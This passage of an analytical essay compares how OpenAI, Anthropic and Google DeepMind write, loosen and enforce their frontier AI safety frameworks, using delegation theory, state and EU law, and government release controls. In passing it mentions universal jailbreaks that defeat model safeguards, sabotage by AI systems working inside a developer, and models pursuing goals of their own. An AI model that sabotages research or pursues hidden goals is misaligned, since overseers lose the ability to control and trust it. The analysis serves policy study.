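OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. It must first "rigorously confirm" the release and the lack of comparable protections, and judge that reducing its own safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the reduction, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

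When OpenAI introduced the clause, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause is narrower than that description, because it reduces the required safeguards rather than removing them.

The clause's conditions are good, but leadership may not need the clause to accept weaker safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group already considers the baseline risk from other companies' models in its ordinary reviews of whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI attaches none of the clause's conditions to that step. A rival's carelessness could therefore make weaker safeguards count as sufficient without OpenAI formally adjusting its requirements or announcing anything.

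Google DeepMind uses only the ordinary route. For misuse, its staff may conclude that a release adds little risk because similar public models have weaker protections, and the company requires no separate approval or public acknowledgment. It leaves rivals' models out of the corresponding test for AI research and misalignment, although it still considers them when judging security. This difference makes sense because a criminal with access to one unguarded model may gain little from another, while a rival's uncontrollable model does not make a company's own model safer.

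Anthropic's clauses work the other way round, because its two duties to delay apply only when rivals are clearly behind or are all careful. Anthropic has no duty to delay in the case that matters most, when some rival has a similar model and weak safeguards.

Most situations will probably fall into that middle case. Leading American companies are usually within months of one another, so clear evidence of a lasting lead will be rare. The alternative condition is also hard to meet, because a single careless competitor is enough to make it fail. If each of five competitors had an independent 80% chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, all five could do so only about a third of the time.

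The burden of proof also differs. OpenAI must confirm a rival's conduct before loosening its requirements, so the stricter limit stays in place when the facts are uncertain. Anthropic's duty to delay applies only if it has evidence about its rivals, so without that evidence leadership is not bound to delay. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgment. OpenAI's clause is closer here to what the theory recommends, because doubt is most likely when competition has made leadership eager to go ahead.

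### Whether competitor clauses are worth having

Anthropic defends its approach by citing a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

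This is a serious argument. In the running example, it means that δ can be positive, and a rule with no exception for rivals' actions would sometimes require a pointless sacrifice. A company might also rewrite such a rule when the situation arose. Stating the exception in advance at least lets outsiders see its conditions and object to them.

Conditional promises can also help developers cooperate. If every leading developer promised to delay whenever all the others could show that their models were safe, each could be careful without fear of falling behind. But a single developer that doesn't cooperate would release all the others from their promises, leaving them free to lower their standards too. Anthropic's promise to try to match a rival's better safeguards doesn't have this drawback, since it can only raise standards.

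The main objection is that measuring marginal risk can make every developer's contribution look negligible. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 2% if at least one unguarded model is available, and zero if there are none. Two developers each release one. Each can truthfully argue that withdrawing its own model would not reduce the risk, yet together they have created all of it. A regulator considering both developers would want both to add safeguards, while a framework applied to one developer at a time might permit both releases.

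OpenAI's condition that it must stay ahead of the rival does not fully solve this. Suppose its safeguards stop 90% of misuse attempts and the rival's stop 30%. OpenAI could fall to 31% and still be ahead, so the protection comes from the other condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase. But several developers could each make a change too small to count as meaningful, and each change would become part of the baseline for the next. The limit would hold better if OpenAI measured increases against the risk level on a fixed date.

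It also matters who judges the rival, because leadership has a commercial reason to exaggerate both the rival's capability and the weakness of its safeguards, and may do so sincerely. Anthropic addresses part of this problem through disclosure. If it determines that the industry-wide risk is high and relies even partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models and protections compare with its competitors', how that comparison affected its decision, and what benefits it expects from continuing. It must also describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. This last requirement is useful because regulation that binds every developer could reduce the bias that comes from competition.

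A better competitor clause would combine OpenAI's burden of proof with Anthropic's consent rule. The limit would stay in place until someone confirmed the rival's conduct, and people who don't gain from the sale would have to approve any loosening by vote before release. The clause would also need to cover every decision in which rivals' models count in favor of release. Otherwise leadership could make the same argument in the ordinary assessment and avoid the vote.

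## Testing whether the limits last once they bind

If leadership can rewrite a limit, the limit restrains leadership only to the extent that rewriting it would have consequences they want to avoid. Leadership also has a reason to rewrite a limit rather than override it, because they face the consequences of an override with each model but those of a rewrite only once.

In the running example, a penalty of 0.16 per override is enough to make leadership keep to the 0.8 cap for every ordinary model. Keeping to the cap adds an average of 0.0213 per model to leadership's loss. If removing the cap also adds 0.16 to that loss, leadership is better off removing it once it expects to release eight models under the new text. Anthropic released four models between September and 9 November 2026, and at that pace eight would take less than six months.

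### How each company changes its framework

Anthropic's board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before it approves a change to the policy, but the trust has no veto. A Risk Report in which marginal risk plays a major role needs the trust's approval, but the board could delete that requirement after only consulting the trust. Directors may be reluctant to delete it because the trust has some say over who sits on the board.

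Anthropic also gives little notice of policy changes. In its May 2025 policy, it promised to publish a new version before any change took effect, but the current policy lets it publish on the effective date. Anthropic records every change in a changelog, usually with a reason, so outsiders can trace the changes, but only once they are in force or about to be.

OpenAI expects to keep updating its Preparedness Framework. It has a more detailed procedure for updating its separate compliance document, the OpenAI *Frontier Governance Framework*. Several executives and the Safety Advisory Group may propose updates, and the legal department oversees the process. The company presents material updates to the board's Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", which is weaker than approval. It publishes its reasons for them within 30 days. Google DeepMind's annual review can loosen a limit as easily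 as tighten it.

A waiting period would make all these rules stronger. If a looser limit took effect only six months after publication, leadership could not use it for the model that had made the old limit inconvenient. Stricter limits could still apply at once, since the public has little reason to fear them given leadership's bias.

### Narrowing a standard eight days before its first use

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, changed one footnote to the ASL-3 Security Standard, the protections against theft of model weights that Anthropic required for its more dangerous models. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it had to protect against. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It defined sophisticated insiders as those who have persistent access to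 the systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access, which makes them the employees best placed to steal the weights.

Crouse (2025) reports in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that Anthropic announced its first use of ASL-3 on 22 May. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes Claude Opus 4 as the first model deployed under the standard. Anthropic therefore narrowed the standard eight days before first having to meet it.

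If Anthropic had needed ASL-3 security and been unable to provide it or an equivalent interim measure, its policy would have required it to delete the model's weights and pause training of any model at least as capable. Anthropic presented the new protections as a precaution because it had not established that Claude Opus 4 needed them. But its own rules required them unless the company could show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

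Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" and explained it in the changelog. It argued that the main danger from weapons assistance was that many people might get an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any request) was more likely than theft to cause this. Few employees could steal a model, it reasoned, so they did not much affect the risk. For automated research, it said the danger was sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which doesn't depend on theft.

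The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable, but the one about numbers is weak, since a single thief could publish the weights for everyone. Anthropic evidently still saw insiders as a problem, because its *Activating ASL3 protections* lists defenses against "more sophisticated insider threats" among the things the company would keep improving.

Six weeks earlier, in version 2.1, the company had dropped another promise that was about to fall due. In 2023 it had promised to define the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that when asked about this, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic said it dropped the promise because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels, which is probably true but was also true when it made the promise.

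The timing shows that Anthropic could narrow a requirement just before meeting it, without needing any outsider's agreement. None of this shows that its security was inadequate, or that it changed the footnote because it would otherwise have failed to meet the requirement. The change still matters because Anthropic's clearest current promise is to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, so today's limit starts from a standard that does not cover sophisticated insiders.

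### Dropping the commitment to pause

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made a much larger change. The old policy committed Anthropic to restricting deployment and further training if it could not show that the required safeguards were in place. The new policy removed that general commitment and reclassified the most demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

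Anthropic gave three reasons besides the collective action problem of pausing while rivals continue:

- The thresholds were more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.
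- American politics had shifted toward competitiveness and growth, so the federal action that the company had hoped for had not come.
- The higher safety levels might be impossible to reach alone. The research organization RAND judged its top level of security for model weights, SL5, "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would betray the policy's intent. It chose to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

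The old commitment always had an exception. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival close to causing a global catastrophe. Later versions required much less. They said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky cites this kind of language as evidence that the company had always reserved the right to revise its key commitments.

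Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI point out that version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework reversed the default. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals lagged. It now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when nobody can tell what rivals are doing, because the default then applies.

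Their first reaction was negative. They thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. A pause would also have shown the world that Anthropic considered the danger serious. A Risk Report in which Anthropic admits high risk and justifies going ahead will not have the same effect.

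They became more positive after closer study. Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the commitment and paused, but it believed it would then lose its place at the frontier. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate its marginal risk. Or it could drop the commitment openly and publish more about its risks, which they considered the best option. They also noted that the old rule was flawed because it gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission would bring expensive safeguards or a pause.

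They still thought Anthropic could have promised more, whatever its rivals did. For example, it could have committed to minimum staffing for its safety goals or required the board to approve the deployment of models above a certain capability.

Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that from now on "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". He accepts that keeping a mistaken promise could be worse than breaking it, and he thanks the company for announcing the change before it needed to. But he argues that people had relied on the promise, including recruits and people who supported voluntary commitments over regulation.

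The dispute over what Anthropic had promised is partly about what its employees said. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, once dismissed a critic's claim that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause, and quoted its commitment to do so. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Drake Thomas, another employee, defends version 3.0 as an improvement but concedes that the original text and many colleagues' statements made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. He says staff were discussing something like the new approach as early as January 2025, more than a year before outsiders learned of it.

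Karnofsky had treated the angry reaction to broken commitments as a further reason to avoid making them. In reply, Mowshowitz makes the point most useful for delegation theory, that the anger was the enforcement mechanism. A voluntary framework has no court or regulator behind it, so a company is held to its promises mostly by the trust it would lose if it broke or rewrote them.

That penalty seems to have been modest. Investors still bought heavily into Anthropic's stock market listing nine months after the rewrite. But investors are not the people who felt betrayed, and the company may have lost recruits or goodwill that a share price does not measure.

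### How strict a limit a weak penalty can support

*Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) studies rules that the agent can always break. The agent is a government inclined to overspend. Society can deter violations only with penalties, which have a maximum size and hurt society as well as the government.

They find that the best rule imposes either no penalty or the largest one available. Under a condition on how likely different states are, the best rule is a spending limit with the largest penalty for any breach, however small. Milder penalties for smaller breaches would invite more of them, and society would share the harm each time.

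Society should expect breaches only when the largest available penalty is weak and the circumstances that lead to them are rare. If those circumstances are common, society does better to loosen the limit until the agent is willing to comply.

The running example shows the difference. With every state equally likely, the tightest cap that leadership will always keep is

1 + b − √P,

where P is the largest penalty, measured on leadership's scale of loss. With b at 0.2, a penalty of 0.16 supports the ideal cap of 0.8, but a penalty of 0.04 supports only a cap of 1. If the penalty hurts the public as much as leadership, the public should accept the looser cap, because a stricter one would lead to breaches and penalties without improving the result.

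In the earlier case where models fit for wide release are rare, the best cap is 0.6 if penalties are strong. If the penalty is only 0.04, the best cap is about 0.87, and leadership breaks it for roughly 2% of models. Raising the cap to 1 would prevent those breaches but give leadership too much freedom over the far more numerous models below that 2%.

A limit that a company sometimes breaks can still work, but only if leadership admits the breach and takes the largest penalty available. Leadership escapes that penalty if it can rewrite the limit before breaking it.

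### Correction or removal

Halac and Yared's result supports part of Anthropic's case. If the company could never have endured the pause its policy required, public disapproval was too weak to enforce the old limit, and a looser limit that the company would keep might protect the public just as well. But Halac and Yared's remedy is to loosen the limit only until the agent will keep it, not to remove it.

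Suppose the old cap was 0.6 when the best one was 0.8. Raising it to 0.8 would reduce the public's loss from 0.04 to 0.0293. Abolishing it would leave the loss at 0.04, so the public would gain nothing even though the cap was too tight.

Anthropic's reasons also support different remedies. The difficulty of Anthropic reaching the highest security levels on its own is a reason to loosen the limit. Ambiguous test results are a reason to bring in outside judges or to say who bears the burden of proof. Slow government action weakens the hope that others will follow, but it does not by itself make Anthropic's models safer to release.

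For known chemical and biological weapons, version 3.0 looks like a correction at worst, because Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to maintain them. For automated research, it looks much more like the removal of a limit that was about to bind.

The old policy had a lower threshold for automated research, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it required the company to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks from models pursuing goals of their own. Version 3.0 dropped this threshold two weeks after Anthropic admitted that it was becoming hard to rule out, and kept only a higher one, based on a doubling of the pace of AI progress. (Anthropic did publish a report on sabotage risks for Claude Opus 4.6, so it did some of the work anyway.)

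In November, Anthropic determined that it had met a revised version of the higher threshold. Under the old policy, the company would have had to pause at a closely related threshold unless its security was strong enough to stop state-backed thieves. The definitions differ, so the old rule might not have applied on that date, but the limit would probably have become a practical problem within nine months of its removal.

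The six-week delay of pretraining resembles what the old rule might have required, but leadership chose it and will decide when it ends. Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Whether six weeks counts is debatable, and a voluntary delay is better evidence of leadership's bias than of the framework's strength.

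OpenAI's framework has changed under similar conditions. In April 2025, as Fortune noted, the company dropped its rule against releasing models above "medium" risk. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old rule applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, and the current version still requires sufficient safeguards above the High threshold.

OpenAI is rewriting its framework and wants to extend its safeguards to cover training as well as deployment, which would make the framework stricter. A model has now crossed the Critical threshold, so the rewrite will test whether OpenAI keeps the duty to halt development at that point.

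### What the law adds

A law can add penalties for breaking a framework and reduce the company's control over amendments. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which later amendments made similar to California's law, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show compliance with the EU AI Act, which is binding.

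| | What the developer must publish | Must it follow its own text? | How it must justify changes | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Its framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Yes | Publish the new text and the reasons within 30 days of a material change | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Its framework, and similar reports | Yes | Much as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
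| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of its framework and model reports where needed; the full texts go to the EU's AI Office | Yes, for signatories | Record how and why it changed the text, and send the new version to the AI Office | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The main improvement is in the third column. Before these laws, a company that ignored its own framework risked only its reputation. California's attorney general can now sue it. The state also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are complying.

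The laws restrict amendments much less. A developer in California could loosen its framework on Monday, release a model on Tuesday that the old text would have forbidden, and wait nearly a month to publish its reasons. Anthropic's changelog entry for version 2.2 would probably have met such a requirement. Having to publish reasons makes it harder for a company to change a limit quietly, but the company still decides what the limit is.

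The American fines are also small compared with what an early release can earn. California's framework requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Even a company at that threshold takes in $1 million about every 18 hours.

Suppose a larger company has annual revenue of $50 billion and a new model would add 10% to it, or about $13.7 million a day. California's largest fine for one violation would equal less than two hours of the extra sales, New York's a little over five hours, and the European maximum of $1.5 billion about 110 days. These comparisons may understate the fines' effect, because profit is smaller than revenue and a prosecutor might find several violations in one release. But a company that expects to escape punishment half the time will treat each fine as half its size.

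The American fines alone could not keep a large company within a limit it badly wanted to break. The European fine might, especially because the European Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. A lawsuit in California would still add publicity, legal expense and forced disclosure of internal documents, which may worry leadership more than the fine.

### Which document the law covers

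OpenAI and Anthropic address these laws mainly through separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May and said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. The new document serves as OpenAI's official framework in California and as the public summary of its framework in Europe. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, and says in its voluntary policy that it addresses the definitions in California's law in separate compliance documents.

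Readers who want to know what leadership may legally do therefore have to read the compliance document. Breaking a promise made only in the voluntary document would not by itself breach the duty to follow the official framework. It could still cause legal trouble, because California also bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's compliance document covers more kinds of harm than its Preparedness Framework. It includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion in damage, a threshold far below the Preparedness Framework's bar for severe harm. It also covers harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework no longer tracks.

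But it sets looser limits. Its top tier for cyberattacks repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word but omits the duty to halt development. OpenAI instead adopts a general rule that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels unless further measures sufficiently reduce that risk. The company says it "may" seek advice from outside experts.

This is what one would expect if penalties encourage vaguer promises. A developer that writes its own limit and is fined for breaching it has a reason to write one that it can never clearly breach, and a larger fine strengthens that reason. In the running example, leadership never wants exposure above 1.2, so it could promise not to exceed that level, comply perfectly and keep full discretion.

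The comparison doesn't prove that fear of fines shaped the text. The compliance document has to satisfy two legal systems, and OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on who decides about deployment. A penalty can also make a precise promise more valuable, because customers and rivals have more reason to believe it. Companies that want to be trusted may then promise more, while others promise as little as possible.

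Larger fines would therefore work best if the laws also set minimum requirements for a framework's content. They could require each framework to state a measurable condition for holding back a model, and delay any loosening of the framework until a regulator had seen the reasons. At present the laws mostly require developers to describe their approach, so a company can comply fully without setting a strict limit.

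### When the government sets the limit

In 2026 the US government also began to restrict releases directly. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, describes a June executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

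On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The department allowed Anthropic to release them again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis concludes that this is, in practice, a licensing system.

In these cases an outside principal imposed a limit that leadership could not amend, and the sanction was far heavier than a Californian fine. The two models were off the market for nineteen days, or about 5% of a year. If they earned more than about 58% of Anthropic's revenue, Anthropic lost more in sales from their withdrawal than it would have paid under the largest European fine.

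But delegation theory assumes that the principal announces the permitted decisions in advance, so that the agent can use its knowledge to choose among them. Here the government decided case by case. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026), the government was still refusing to publish details of its framework in early November. A company that can't tell where the limit is may hold back a safe model for fear of a ban, or release a dangerous one because nobody objected.

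The government's aims may also differ from the public's. It might restrict a model to keep it from foreign rivals, or allow a risky one because the military wants it. Early access to a model gives officials their own evidence, which is better than relying on a company's word. But without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials used that evidence to protect the public or for some other purpose.
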